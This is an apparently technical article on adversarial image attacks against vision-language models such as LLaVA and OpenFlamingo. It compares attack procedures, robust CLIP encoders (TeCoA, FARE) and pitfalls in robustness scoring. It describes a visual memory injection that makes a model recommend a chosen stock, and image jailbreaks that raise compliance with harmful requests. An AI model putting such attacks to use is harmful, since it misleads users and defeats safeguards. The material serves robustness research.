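More iterations help less when the altered image has to work in situations the attacker did not optimise for. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL and two other recent models at 8/255. With their altered images, the model responds normally until the user asks, for example, which stock to buy, and then it recommends GameStop. On Qwen3-VL, 2,000 iterations did much better than 500, but 8,000 brought no consistent gain and lowered success on conversations the attack had not used, which they attribute to overfitting. They also started APGD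 with a step of 0.1ε, a tenth of their 2023 value, so the best initial step evidently varies between set-ups.

The levelling-off point differs again for attacks that don't use the language model and instead make one image resemble another to several image encoders. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports that returns begin to diminish at around 300 iterations for these attacks, though success still improves after 1,000. The number of iterations that is enough for one kind of attack therefore can't be used to predict how many another kind needs.

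### Whether the attack was strong enough

The 2023 test was enough to show that an undefended model was not robust, even though the attack used a single caption and stopped before the score had levelled off. A robust score is an upper bound on the model's score under the strongest possible attack, and on COCO at 4/255 it was already below the score of shuffled captions. A stronger attack could have lowered it by at most 1.69 points.

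Schlarmann and Hein did not test a defended model. If they had, a high score could have been due to the short search or the single caption rather than the defence.

Their own results show that the attack missed some possible damage, even on a model that was easy to break. In the four-example version of OK-VQA at 4/255, altering only the image being asked about reduced accuracy to 1.12%, while altering all five images reduced it to 1.22%. An attacker who may alter all five images can leave four of them alone, so the lowest achievable accuracy can't be higher in the second case. The difference is only about one correct answer in 1,000.

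Running the attack for longer on every image would have been a slow and inefficient remedy. At the speed quoted for LLaVA, 5,000 iterations on 1,000 images would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, or six weeks on one GPU, for a single dataset and budget. Most of that time would go on images whose captions were already wrong, and the attack would still target only one of the five references. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested a robust encoder in 2024, they found that a better-organised attack could remove more than half of the COCO score that remained after the 2023 attack.

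## The multi-stage attack of 2024, step by step

Schlarmann and colleagues had trained new versions of CLIP's image encoder to resist small changes to the image, and they needed a better test of this defence. They wanted to measure how well LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo worked with these encoders under attack. Their test runs several attacks in a row and skips images on which an earlier attack has succeeded, as does AutoAttack, which two of the four researchers, Croce and Hein, had built previously.

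Speed also mattered because the team tested two models, each with five encoders, on four datasets at two perturbation budgets, for a total of 80 tests of 500 images each. At the speeds they measured on OpenFlamingo, all 80 tests would have taken about 1,000 hours with the 2023 attack and about 130 with the new one.

### Two ways to train a robust encoder

The team compared two training methods, TeCoA and FARE. Both start from the original CLIP encoder and continue training it on attacked images.

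TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats CLIP as a classifier. CLIP can sort pictures into classes without special training, because it can compare the vector of an image with the vectors of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and pick the closest. The score for class *k* is the cosine similarity between the image vector φ(*x*) and the text vector ψ(*t*<sub>k</sub>):

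$$f_k(\phi, x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy for the correct class *y*:

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp f_k(\phi, x)\Big) - f_y(\phi, x)$$

At each training step, PGD first searches for a small change to the image that raises this loss. The training then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

FARE, the team's own method, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ<sub>Org</sub>, and trains the new one to give an attacked image *z* the same vector that the original gives the clean image *x*:

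$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

When this loss is small, the new encoder's output is close to the original's on both clean and attacked images. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo were trained on the original encoder's vectors, so they can use the new encoder without retraining.

TeCoA has no such safeguard, because its loss involves only the class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The encoder can distort anything that doesn't help separate those classes. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same cosine similarity to every text, so TeCoA's loss is the same for both. But LLaVA's connecting network uses the raw numbers, so if the encoder produced (30, 40) instead of (3, 4), the network would receive inputs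 ten times larger than those it was trained on.

FARE's loss also protects CLIP's use as a classifier, even though it contains no text. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a limit on how much the similarity to any text *t* can change:

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

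Here φ<sub>FT</sub> is the newly trained encoder. If both vectors have length 10 and are 0.5 apart, their cosine similarities with any third vector differ by at most 0.1.

The team trained each method at two budgets, changing the training images by up to 2/255 for TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 and by up to 4/255 for TeCoA-4 and FARE-4. Training ran for two passes through ImageNet, or 20,000 training steps of 128 images each, with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

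Mao and colleagues had trained only a smaller encoder, so the team trained the TeCoA versions themselves. To check that their settings didn't put TeCoA at a disadvantage, they also retrained the smaller encoder with the same amount of computation as the original. The retrained encoder reached 53.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, compared with 35.8% for the original, and did about equally well on other datasets.

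They also measured how far each encoder's vectors lay from those of the original CLIP on 500 ImageNet pictures. The figures are average squared distances, and the attack was a 100-step APGD run at 4/255 that pushed the vectors as far away as it could:

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
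| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

An attack adds little to the distance for TeCoA, so its output is fairly stable, but even on clean images that output is far from the inputs the language model was trained on. The comparison favours FARE because FARE's training minimises this distance.

CLIP's encoder produces one vector for each square of the image and one more, the class token, for the image as a whole. FARE's loss covers only the class token. This could have weakened the defence, because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors of all the squares, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer. The team reports that training on all the vectors needed more memory and computation but brought no improvement.

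### The procedure for captions

The attack uses all five human captions of each image in COCO and Flickr30k:

1. Run APGD for 100 iterations in half precision against one of the five captions, with an initial step size of ε.
2. Let the model write a caption for the altered image and compute its CIDEr score against all five human captions.
3. Stop attacking the image if the score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k.
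4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with each of the other four captions on the images that remain.
5. For every image still left, find the human caption whose attack led to the lowest score. Attack that caption again in single precision, starting from the altered image that the earlier run produced.
6. Take the lowest score found for each image and average over all images, including those dropped along the way.

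Suppose the five half-precision runs on a COCO image give scores of 62, 35, 48, 21 and 30. None is below 10, so the image reaches the single-precision stage. The fourth run gave the lowest score, so the single-precision run starts from that run's altered image and again works against the fourth caption. If this lowers the score to 14, the image counts as 14 in the average. If the second run had given 8 instead of 35, the image would have counted as 8 and the attack would have skipped the remaining four runs.

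The last run takes a lot of compute, so it starts from an already damaging image to avoid repeating the search. APGD returns the altered image with the highest loss it has found, so the last run should not end with a lower loss than it started with. But a higher loss doesn't guarantee a lower CIDEr score, so the attack has to keep the lowest score from all the runs rather than the score from the last one.

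Schlarmann and colleagues chose thresholds of 10 for COCO and 2 for Flickr30k so that each would be less than 10% of LLaVA's original score. They are 8.7% and 2.6% of its clean scores, respectively. OpenFlamingo has lower clean scores but the same thresholds, so its COCO threshold is 12.5% of the clean score with the original CLIP and 14.9% with TeCoA-4.

### The procedure for questions

For VQAv2 and TextVQA, the half-precision runs attack the five most frequent of the ten human answers. The threshold is 0, so the attack drops a question only when its score can't fall any further.

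Annotators often give the same short answer. If six wrote "blue", three wrote "navy" and one wrote "teal", the attack has only three different answers to target. The published description doesn't cover such cases, so anyone who rebuilds the attack has to decide whether to repeat answers or stop at three.

The questions that remain after the untargeted runs go through targeted attacks in single precision. On VQAv2, one attack targets the answer "Maybe" and another targets "Word". On TextVQA, the team used only "Maybe" because they found the "Word" attack unnecessary.

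| Setting | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References attacked | 5 captions | 5 captions | 5 most frequent answers | 5 most frequent answers |
| Image dropped when the score is | below 10 | below 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Untargeted single-precision run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted single-precision runs | None | None | "Maybe", "Word" | "Maybe" |
| Most runs per image | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

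The paper doesn't explain why it uses these two words, but a targeted attack has an advantage on questions with more than one accepted answer. Suppose five annotators answered "yes" and five answered "no". An untargeted attack on "yes" may turn the model's answer into "no", which gets full marks, and an attack on "no" may turn it back. An attack towards "Maybe" lowers the probability of both answers, and "Maybe" scores 0 as long as no annotator wrote it. "Word" may be an easy target for LLaVA because its prompt ends by asking for a single word or phrase.

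The last run, in single precision, is described as "a similar attack" to the earlier ones, with no separate iteration count. The natural reading is that it uses 100 iterations, which makes the longest possible untargeted search 600 iterations per image.

### What the filtering saves

Suppose a test has 500 images and each half-precision pass drops 40% of those that remain. The five passes then attack 500, 300, 180, 108 and 65 images, about 1,153 runs in total instead of the 2,500 needed without filtering. After the fifth pass, 39 images are left for single precision.

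In general, if a share *q* of the images survives each pass, the number of half-precision runs on *N* images is

$$N\,(1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4) = N\,\frac{1 - q^5}{1 - q}$$

and *Nq*<sup>5</sup> images reach the last stage. The cost depends heavily on how easily the model breaks:

| Dropped after each pass | Half-precision runs | Images left for single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 526 | 0 |
| 40% | 1,153 | 39 |
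| 10% | 2,048 | 295 |
| None | 2,500 | 500 |

In a real test, the share of images dropped won't be the same in every pass, because the early passes remove the easy images, leaving the harder ones for later. The table still shows why testing an undefended model takes little more compute than a single short attack, since the model fails on most images in the first pass.

On a well-defended model, filtering saves much less. If 10% of the images are dropped after each pass and every run has 100 iterations, the attack takes about 205,000 half-precision iterations and 30,000 single-precision ones. The 2023 attack, at 500 iterations per image, takes 250,000, all in single precision. The totals are nearly the same, so most of the saving comes from the faster half-precision arithmetic.

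### The comparison with the 2023 attack

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the old and new attacks on OpenFlamingo-9B, with 200 samples from COCO and 200 from VQAv2. They used the original CLIP encoder and FARE-4, their most robust one. Averaged over the eight settings, the old attack took 5 hours and 8 minutes (about 92 seconds per image), and the new one took 40 minutes (about 12 seconds per image).

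| Dataset and score | Encoder | Budget | 2023 attack | Multi-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | CLIP | 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| COCO, CIDEr | CLIP | 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| COCO, CIDEr | FARE-4 | 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO, CIDEr | FARE-4 | 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| VQAv2, accuracy in % | CLIP | 2/255 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| VQAv2, accuracy in % | CLIP | 4/255 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| VQAv2, accuracy in % | FARE-4 | 2/255 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
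| VQAv2, accuracy in % | FARE-4 | 4/255 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

The multi-stage attack gave a lower score than the 2023 attack in all eight settings. With FARE-4, OpenFlamingo's clean COCO score was 74.1. The 2023 attack alone would suggest that the model kept about 92% of this captioning score at 2/255, but the multi-stage attack shows that it kept at most about 41%. For questions, the estimate falls less, from 82% of the clean accuracy to 57%.

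The team designed the attack so that it "completely breaks the original models" with a manageable amount of computation. The 2023 attack had already come close to breaking them completely, so the new attack improves on it mainly against the defended model.

The new attack differs from the old one in several ways, so it isn't possible to say which change made it stronger. It uses five references instead of one, starts several searches, keeps the worst result, and then continues from the most damaging image. On questions, it may also try to produce a chosen wrong answer. The team doesn't give the old attack's iteration count in this comparison. It was 500 in the 2023 study, so the two searches may have been of similar length.

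Filtering cannot have lowered the scores, because skipping a run can only leave a score the same or higher. Half precision is also an unlikely cause, since rounding makes the gradient less accurate. The most plausible explanation for the large drop on COCO is that a model's output can move away from one caption while still matching the other four. But five runs against the same caption, with the worst result kept, would also have lowered the score. The team didn't test that version, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from using different captions and how much from repeated attempts.

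The cause of the faster running time is also unclear. Half precision and filtering both save time, but the comparison reports only their combined effect, averaged over a model that the attack breaks immediately and one that resists it.

The VQAv2 figures for the undefended encoder also disagree with the team's main results. In the comparison, OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP kept an accuracy of 4.1% at 4/255, but in the main test on 500 images it kept 0.0%. An accuracy of 4.1% on 200 questions means that at least eight earned some credit. If both tests had used the same attack, finding that many among 200 and almost none among 500 would be very unlikely. The attacks probably differed, possibly in the targeted runs towards "Maybe" and "Word". The FARE-4 scores agree better, at 21.4% in the comparison and 21.0% in the main test.

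### Results for LLaVA

The main test used 500 random images per dataset for the attacks and all available images for the clean scores. Each cell gives the clean score, the score at 2/255 and the score at 4/255 for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Encoder | COCO, CIDEr | Flickr30k, CIDEr | VQAv2, % | TextVQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.6 / 1.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
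| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 23.2 / 15.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 24.1 / 12.1 / 8.8 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 29.5 / 17.5 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 27.9 / 19.5 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 31.4 / 22.8 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |

With the original CLIP, LLaVA's COCO score at 4/255 was 3.1, about the same as that of human captions shuffled between pictures, which score about 3.0. All four robust encoders preserved a substantial part of the performance, but none came close to the clean scores. FARE-4, the best of them on COCO, lost 44% of its clean score at 2/255 and 60% at 4/255.

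Training at the larger budget improves robustness but lowers clean performance. On COCO, FARE-2 keeps 95% of the original clean score and FARE-4 keeps 89%. Under attack at 4/255, FARE-4 scores 40.9 and FARE-2 scores 31.0. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer FARE-2.

FARE had higher clean scores than TeCoA at the same training budget on all four datasets, and the gap was widest for captions. Its advantage under attack was smaller and less consistent. On VQAv2, TeCoA-4 scored higher than FARE-4 at both attack budgets, by 0.3 and 1.2 points. With 500 questions, an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of roughly two points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

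Results for FARE-2, the lighter version of FARE, were less favourable on OpenFlamingo. At 4/255, it scored lower than TeCoA-2 on all four datasets, for example 17.2% against 20.5% on VQAv2. Every encoder failed almost completely on TextVQA. The highest accuracy at 4/255 was 2.9%, with FARE-4, down from 18.6% on clean images.

### The cost of a robust encoder on other tasks

Schlarmann and colleagues also checked how the new encoders affected performance on unaltered images in tasks other than captioning and short questions. They tested CLIP alone as a classifier on 13 datasets that the robust training had not used. They then tested LLaVA on POPE and on the science questions in ScienceQA that include an image. POPE measures how often a model describes things that aren't there, using questions about whether a named object is in the picture.

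| Encoder | Classification, % | POPE, F1 score | ScienceQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 61.1 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2 | 72.2 | 59.9 |
| FARE-4 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 62.3 |

The encoders rank in the same order on all three tests, and every robust encoder does worse than the original. The losses on ScienceQA are small, perhaps because many of its questions depend more on the text than on fine details of the picture. The drop on POPE is more concerning for a defence meant to stop false descriptions, because it means LLaVA makes more mistakes about which objects are present even in unaltered images.

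The team attacked the classifiers with the first two parts of AutoAttack. At 4/255, average accuracy on the 13 datasets was 0.0% for the original CLIP, 31.9% for TeCoA-4 and 32.4% for FARE-4. On ImageNet, whose labels were used to train TeCoA, TeCoA-4 scored 44.3% and FARE-4 scored 33.3%. TeCoA is therefore the stronger defence for the classes it was trained on, and FARE's advantage appears mainly when the encoder is used for tasks outside its training.

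The team also tried a jailbreak, in which an altered image makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder complied with 12 of 40 such requests when the image was unaltered and 24 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. With FARE-4, it complied with 13 and 15. The defence was weaker at 64/255, where LLaVA complied with 23 requests using FARE-4 and 36 using the original encoder. The team calls this test preliminary and warns that it might overestimate robustness, because they used one existing attack without trying to improve it.

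The team tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 only on clean images, because attacking it would have taken too much computation even with the faster method. The model's COCO score fell from 119.1 with the original CLIP to 111.9 with FARE-2 and 101.4 with FARE-4, much as the smaller model's did.

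## How several references and dropped images change the reported score

Each image has several accepted captions or answers, so an attack can greatly raise the loss on one of them while hardly changing the score.

### When the loss rises and the score doesn't

In the earlier example, six annotators answered "blue", three "navy" and one "teal". Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.70, "navy" 0.20, "teal" 0.02, "maybe" 0.01 and all other answers together 0.07. An attack that cuts the probability of "blue" to 0.01 raises the loss on "blue" from 0.36 to 4.61. If most of that probability moves to "navy", the model answers "navy", and its VQA accuracy on this question falls only from 1 to 0.9.

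The mathematics of the loss makes this outcome fairly likely. If each answer is a single token with logit *z*<sub>k</sub> and probability *p*<sub>k</sub>, the slope of the loss on answer *y* is

$$\frac{\partial L(y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

Gradient ascent on the loss therefore lowers the logit of *y* and raises all the others in proportion to their probabilities. The logit of the most probable alternative rises the most, and when a question has several references, that alternative is often one of the accepted answers.

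The table shows how strongly different attacks push each logit up or down at the start. The attacker can change only the pixels, so the logits won't change exactly in line with these numbers, but the signs show which answers each attack pushes the model towards.

| Attack | "blue" | "navy" | "teal" | "maybe" | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on "blue" | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
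| Raise the loss on "navy" | +0.70 | −0.80 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Raise the loss on "teal" | +0.70 | +0.20 | −0.98 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Raise the sum of these three losses | +1.10 | −0.40 | −0.94 | +0.03 | +0.21 |
| Lower the loss on "maybe" | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.99 | −0.07 |

### Separate runs, a summed loss or a chosen wrong answer

The multi-stage attack runs against each reference separately and keeps the lowest score. In this example, the lowest score may still be 0.9, because the run against "blue" favours "navy", which scores 0.9, and the runs against "navy" and "teal" both favour "blue", which scores 1. Real runs often reach a lower score, because changing the pixels moves many logits at once and may happen to put a wrong answer first.

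Attacking all the accepted answers at once by maximizing the sum of their three losses can backfire. Maximizing the sum pushes the probability of "blue" up, because making "blue" almost certain makes "navy" and "teal" very improbable. If the probability of "blue" rose to 0.98 and the other two fell to one in a million each, the summed loss would grow from 5.9 to 27.7 while the model kept giving the most popular answer.

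A safer joint loss uses the total probability of the set *A* of accepted answers:

$$L_A = -\log \sum_{j \in A} p_j$$

Moving probability from "blue" to "navy" leaves this loss unchanged, so the attack gains only when the accepted answers lose probability as a group.

Summing is less risky for captions, because five captions of the same photograph share many words, and making "horse" less probable raises the loss on all of them. Each iteration takes more computation, since the language model has to process every caption. A hundred iterations on five captions take about as much language-model computation as 500 on one.

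Aiming for a chosen wrong answer, such as "Maybe", avoids the runner-up problem, and it pushes down the most probable accepted answer hardest. But the attack then has to reach one particular answer. If it raises "Maybe" from 0.01 to 0.30 but leaves "blue" at 0.50, the model still gets full marks, so it makes sense to use untargeted runs as well.

### Captions that move away from one reference

CIDEr averages a caption's similarity to each of its references. If an attack removed everything a caption shared with one of its five references and left its similarity to the other four unchanged, the score would fall by only a fifth on average, for example from 100 to 80. But the references usually have words in common, so losing the main noun lowers the caption's similarity to all of them.

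How much a single reference caption covers depends on how consistently people choose their words. Chen and colleagues found that people who describe a picture of an elephant nearly always mention the elephant but use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. The researchers modelled this by assuming that each person uses a given word independently with probability *p* when the object or quality is present. If *p* is 0.3, a single caption contains the word 30% of the time, and at least one of five captions contains it 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 83% of the time. An attack on one caption can therefore partly target a word that most of the other captions don't contain, and lowering that word's probability has little effect on the score.

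The score can also fall when the caption is still good. Vedantam and colleagues reduced words to their stems before comparing sentences, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all counted as "fish". The COCO evaluation server skips this step, so a caption can lose credit there when the form of a verb changes.

Five captions are also a small sample of what people might write. Vedantam and colleagues considered five too few to measure how most people would describe an image, so they collected 50 per image for their own datasets. On COCO, new human captions score 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against forty. An attacked caption that has become less similar to the five references may therefore still be one that other people would write.

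### The lowest of several attempts

The robust score averages each image's lowest score over all runs. Adding a run can lower that minimum but never raise it, whatever the run attacks. Some of the drop from using five references therefore comes from trying five times.

In the COCO example given earlier, the five half-precision runs left an average score of 39.2, but the lowest was 21. A similar gap could arise if all five runs attacked the same caption from different random starting points. If each attempt independently left a score anywhere between 20 and 60 with equal probability, one attempt would give 40 on average. The expected lowest score of *K* attempts would be

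$$20 + \frac{40}{K+1}$$

or 26.7 for five attempts. Real runs on the same image tend to give similar results, so the gain from repetition is usually smaller than this.

The lower figure is still a valid measurement, but we can't conclude from it that the choice of references caused the drop. Comparing a model attacked five times with one attacked once is also unfair, since the first may look weaker only because the search was longer.

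The unaltered image can also count as an attempt, because a change of zero is within any budget. Including it prevents an attack that accidentally improves the model's answer from raising the reported score. For example, a model that answers "teal" on the clean image scores 0.3, and an attack on "teal" may push it to "blue", which scores 1. If the researcher keeps the lower score, the question counts as 0.3.

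### One long run against five short ones

The comparison is fairer when both attacks run for the same number of iterations. Cui, Guan and Zhang came close to this in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with seven robust encoders at a budget of 2/255, using the same 500 examples per dataset for every encoder and attack.

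Their single attack ran APGD for 100 iterations against the first caption or the most frequent answer. Their other attack ran 20 iterations against each of up to five references, at most 100 in total. This second attack used only the opening untargeted runs of the multi-stage attack and left out the final single-precision run and the targeted runs.

Each cell gives the score after the single attack, then the score after the attack on several references. The encoders are named after their training methods, and TRAG is the one Cui and colleagues developed.

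| Encoder | COCO, CIDEr | Flickr30k, CIDEr | VQAv2, % | TextVQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.76 / 40.41 | 32.23 / 19.05 | 39.76 / 40.92 | 12.80 / 13.26 |
| PMG-AFT | 51.50 / 35.78 | 32.27 / 18.28 | 36.06 / 39.06 | 13.14 / 12.60 |
| FARE | 92.47 / 70.05 | 54.34 / 39.44 | 48.14 / 50.74 | 19.82 / 20.90 |
| TGA-ZSR | 57.60 / 42.12 | 33.80 / 20.86 | 38.88 / 41.54 | 14.18 / 13.34 |
| QT-AFT | 91.65 / 71.31 | 54.49 / 37.92 | 47.98 / 49.90 | 19.44 / 19.82 |
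| AGFT | 54.69 / 38.43 | 30.57 / 18.67 | 36.58 / 39.50 | 13.32 / 14.14 |
| TRAG | 93.77 / 73.47 | 55.85 / 40.86 | 48.74 / 51.14 | 19.72 / 21.00 |

For captions, five short runs were clearly better than one long run, lowering the COCO score by a further 22% to 31% and the Flickr30k score by a further 27% to 43%, depending on the encoder. The attack on several references used no more total iterations than the single attack, so extra iterations can't explain the difference.

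On question answering, the short runs were mostly weaker attacks. They left accuracy 1.2 to 3.0 points higher on VQAv2 for all seven encoders, and higher on TextVQA for five of the seven. These gaps are small, but an attack that tries several references and keeps the worst result should normally do at least as well as one that tries a single reference.

One likely reason is that the model usually gives the most frequent answer, and the attack ran only 20 iterations against that answer instead of 100. Runs against rarer answers may achieve little, or even strengthen the most frequent one, as the run against "teal" does in the example. Many questions also have fewer than five different answers. If all ten annotators agreed and the attack used each distinct answer once, it would have run only 20 iterations on that question.

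APGD also spends fewer iterations at each step size in short runs. In a run of 20 iterations, the step size can halve at iterations 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19. The smallest steps therefore get one or two iterations each, compared with about six in a run of 100.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of different references from that of repeated attempts. That would require a third attack, with five runs of 20 iterations against the same caption. For the attack on several references, Cui and colleagues also kept the lowest score "across clean and perturbed inputs", but they don't make clear whether they did the same for the single attack. If they didn't, part of the gap on captions comes from images whose clean caption already scored lower than the attacked ones. The results for questions would then be even more striking, because the attack on several references did worse there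 despite the extra chance at a low score.

The choice of attack can also change the ranking of encoders with similar scores. On COCO, AGFT scored higher than TeCoA under the single attack (54.69 against 53.76) but lower under the attack on several references (38.43 against 40.41). FARE and QT-AFT also swapped places. With 500 images, differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so neither ranking is reliable.

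Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower of two results is the better estimate. For FARE on VQAv2, that is 48.14%, which comes from the single attack rather than the one labelled "Ensemble". Taking the lower score for each question across both attacks would give at most 48.14%, and probably less.

### What dropping an image can cost

Filtering does not raise the reported score on questions, because the multi-stage attack drops a question only when its score is 0. For captions, the attack drops images at small positive scores, which later runs might have lowered.

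The possible error is easy to bound. Let *D* be the set of images that the attack drops out of a total of *n*, *s*<sub>i</sub> the score at which the attack dropped image *i*, and *m*<sub>i</sub> the lowest score it would have reached by continuing. The images outside *D* go through the same runs either way, so the difference between the two robust scores is

$$R_{\text{filtered}} - R_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D}(s_i - m_i) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D} s_i = d\,\bar{s}$$

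where *d* is the share of images dropped and *s̄* is their mean score when dropped. The inequality holds because *m*<sub>i</sub> can't be negative. If the attack drops 60% of the images at a mean score of 5, filtering overstates the robust score by at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

The true error is probably smaller, because attacks rarely push every caption's score to 0. OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP still scored 1.1 on COCO at 4/255. If continuing the attack brought the dropped images down to that level, the overstatement would be 0.6 × (5 − 1.1) = 2.3 points.

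This error hardly matters for an undefended model, since it can't exceed the reported score, which is close to zero. It matters more when two defended models have similar scores. On COCO at 4/255, LLaVA scored 31.0 with FARE-2 and 30.3 with TeCoA-2. If the attack dropped 40% of the images for FARE-2 and 20% for TeCoA-2, and the dropped images had a mean score of 5 in both cases, filtering could overstate the scores by up to 2 points and 1 point respectively. Correcting for this could reverse their order. Schlarmann and colleagues don't report how many images they dropped, but anyone who runs the attack can calculate the bound by dividing the dropped images' total score by *n*.

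A fixed threshold also allows a larger relative error for a weaker model. On COCO, the threshold of 10 is 8.7% of LLaVA's clean score, and OpenFlamingo would need a threshold of about 6.9 to match that percentage. A lower threshold tightens the bound on the error but leaves more images to attack, so the test takes longer.

For the same reason, a positive threshold would be a poor choice for questions. VQA accuracy changes in large steps, and an answer that matches one annotator scores 0.3. If the attack stopped at that score on 20% of the questions, the reported accuracy could be up to 6 percentage points too high.

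### Word weights depend on the images scored

Each image's score depends on which other images are in the set, but the bound treats the robust score as a mean of separate image scores. The CIDEr code in the RL4LMs software library first counts how many images have each phrase in their references, then computes each image's score with weights based on these counts.

With a single image, the CIDEr score is always 0, because every phrase in its references occurs in 100% of the set and so has a weight of zero. In *Cider Metrics for image captioning*, a PyTorch forum user asked why a caption identical to its reference scored 0 when it was the only pair, but not when there were two or more. The CIDEr-D code in *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d* stops with an error if it receives fewer than two captions.

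Larger sets have a milder version of the same problem, because rare words count for relatively more as the set grows. A word that appears in the references for 5% of the images has a weight of log 20 = 3.0, whatever the size of the set. A word that appears in the references for only one image has a weight of log 50 = 3.9 in a set of 50, 6.2 in a set of 500 and 8.5 in a set of 5,000.

Suppose a caption and its reference, reduced to their informative words, share "horse", which appears for 5% of the images. Each also has one word that the other lacks and that appears for only one image. Their cosine similarity for single words is

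$$\frac{3.0^2}{3.0^2 + w^2}$$

where *w* is the weight of the rare words. This gives 0.37 in a set of 50 images, 0.19 in a set of 500 and 0.11 in a set of 5,000. The same caption gets about half the credit for single words when the set grows from 50 to 500.

This can affect filtering if the code recalculates the word weights after dropping images. An attack on 500 images may have only 50 left after several runs. If the weights were recalculated from those 50, a caption's score could cross the threshold without any change in its wording, and the lowest score for an image might come from a run with different weights. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the weights once from the references for all 500 images and using them throughout. Some CIDEr programs also offer fixed word counts from the COCO dataset, which keep the weights the same even when the sample changes.

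Comparisons between clean and attacked scores can have the same problem. Schlarmann and colleagues calculated clean scores on all available images and robust scores on 500, so the two scores may use slightly different weights as well as different images. Cui and colleagues used the same 500 examples for both.

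## What half precision does to the attack's gradient

The half-precision runs of the multi-stage attack save time, but rounding can distort the gradient or turn it into zeros. The attack may then fail on an image it could have broken, which makes the robust score too high.

### The 16-bit format

A half-precision number has one bit for the sign *s*, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. Its value is

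$$(-1)^s \cdot 2^{\,e-15} \cdot \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

where *e* runs from 1 to 30 and *f* from 0 to 1,023. A special rule for *e* = 0 adds some even smaller numbers, which have fewer accurate digits.

Half precision has 1,024 evenly spaced numbers from each power of two up to the next, so the spacing doubles at each power of two. Between 0.5 and 1, the spacing is 1/2048, or about 0.0005. The attack works with pixel values from 0 to 1, so a red value of 180 out of 255 is 0.70588, which half precision rounds to 0.70605.

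| Format | Largest number | Smallest positive number | Spacing between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 65,504 | 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.0005 |
| Single precision | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−45</sup> | 0.00000006 |

Many newer language models run in another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has nearly the range of single precision but only seven fraction bits. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 0.0039 apart, about one full brightness step. A paper that reports a "16-bit" attack should therefore name the format.

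### Small slopes that round to zero

The attack moves each pixel value according to the sign of its slope, so the size of the slope matters only when it is too small for the format to represent. In half precision, a slope below about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in magnitude rounds to zero, and the attack doesn't move that pixel value in that iteration.

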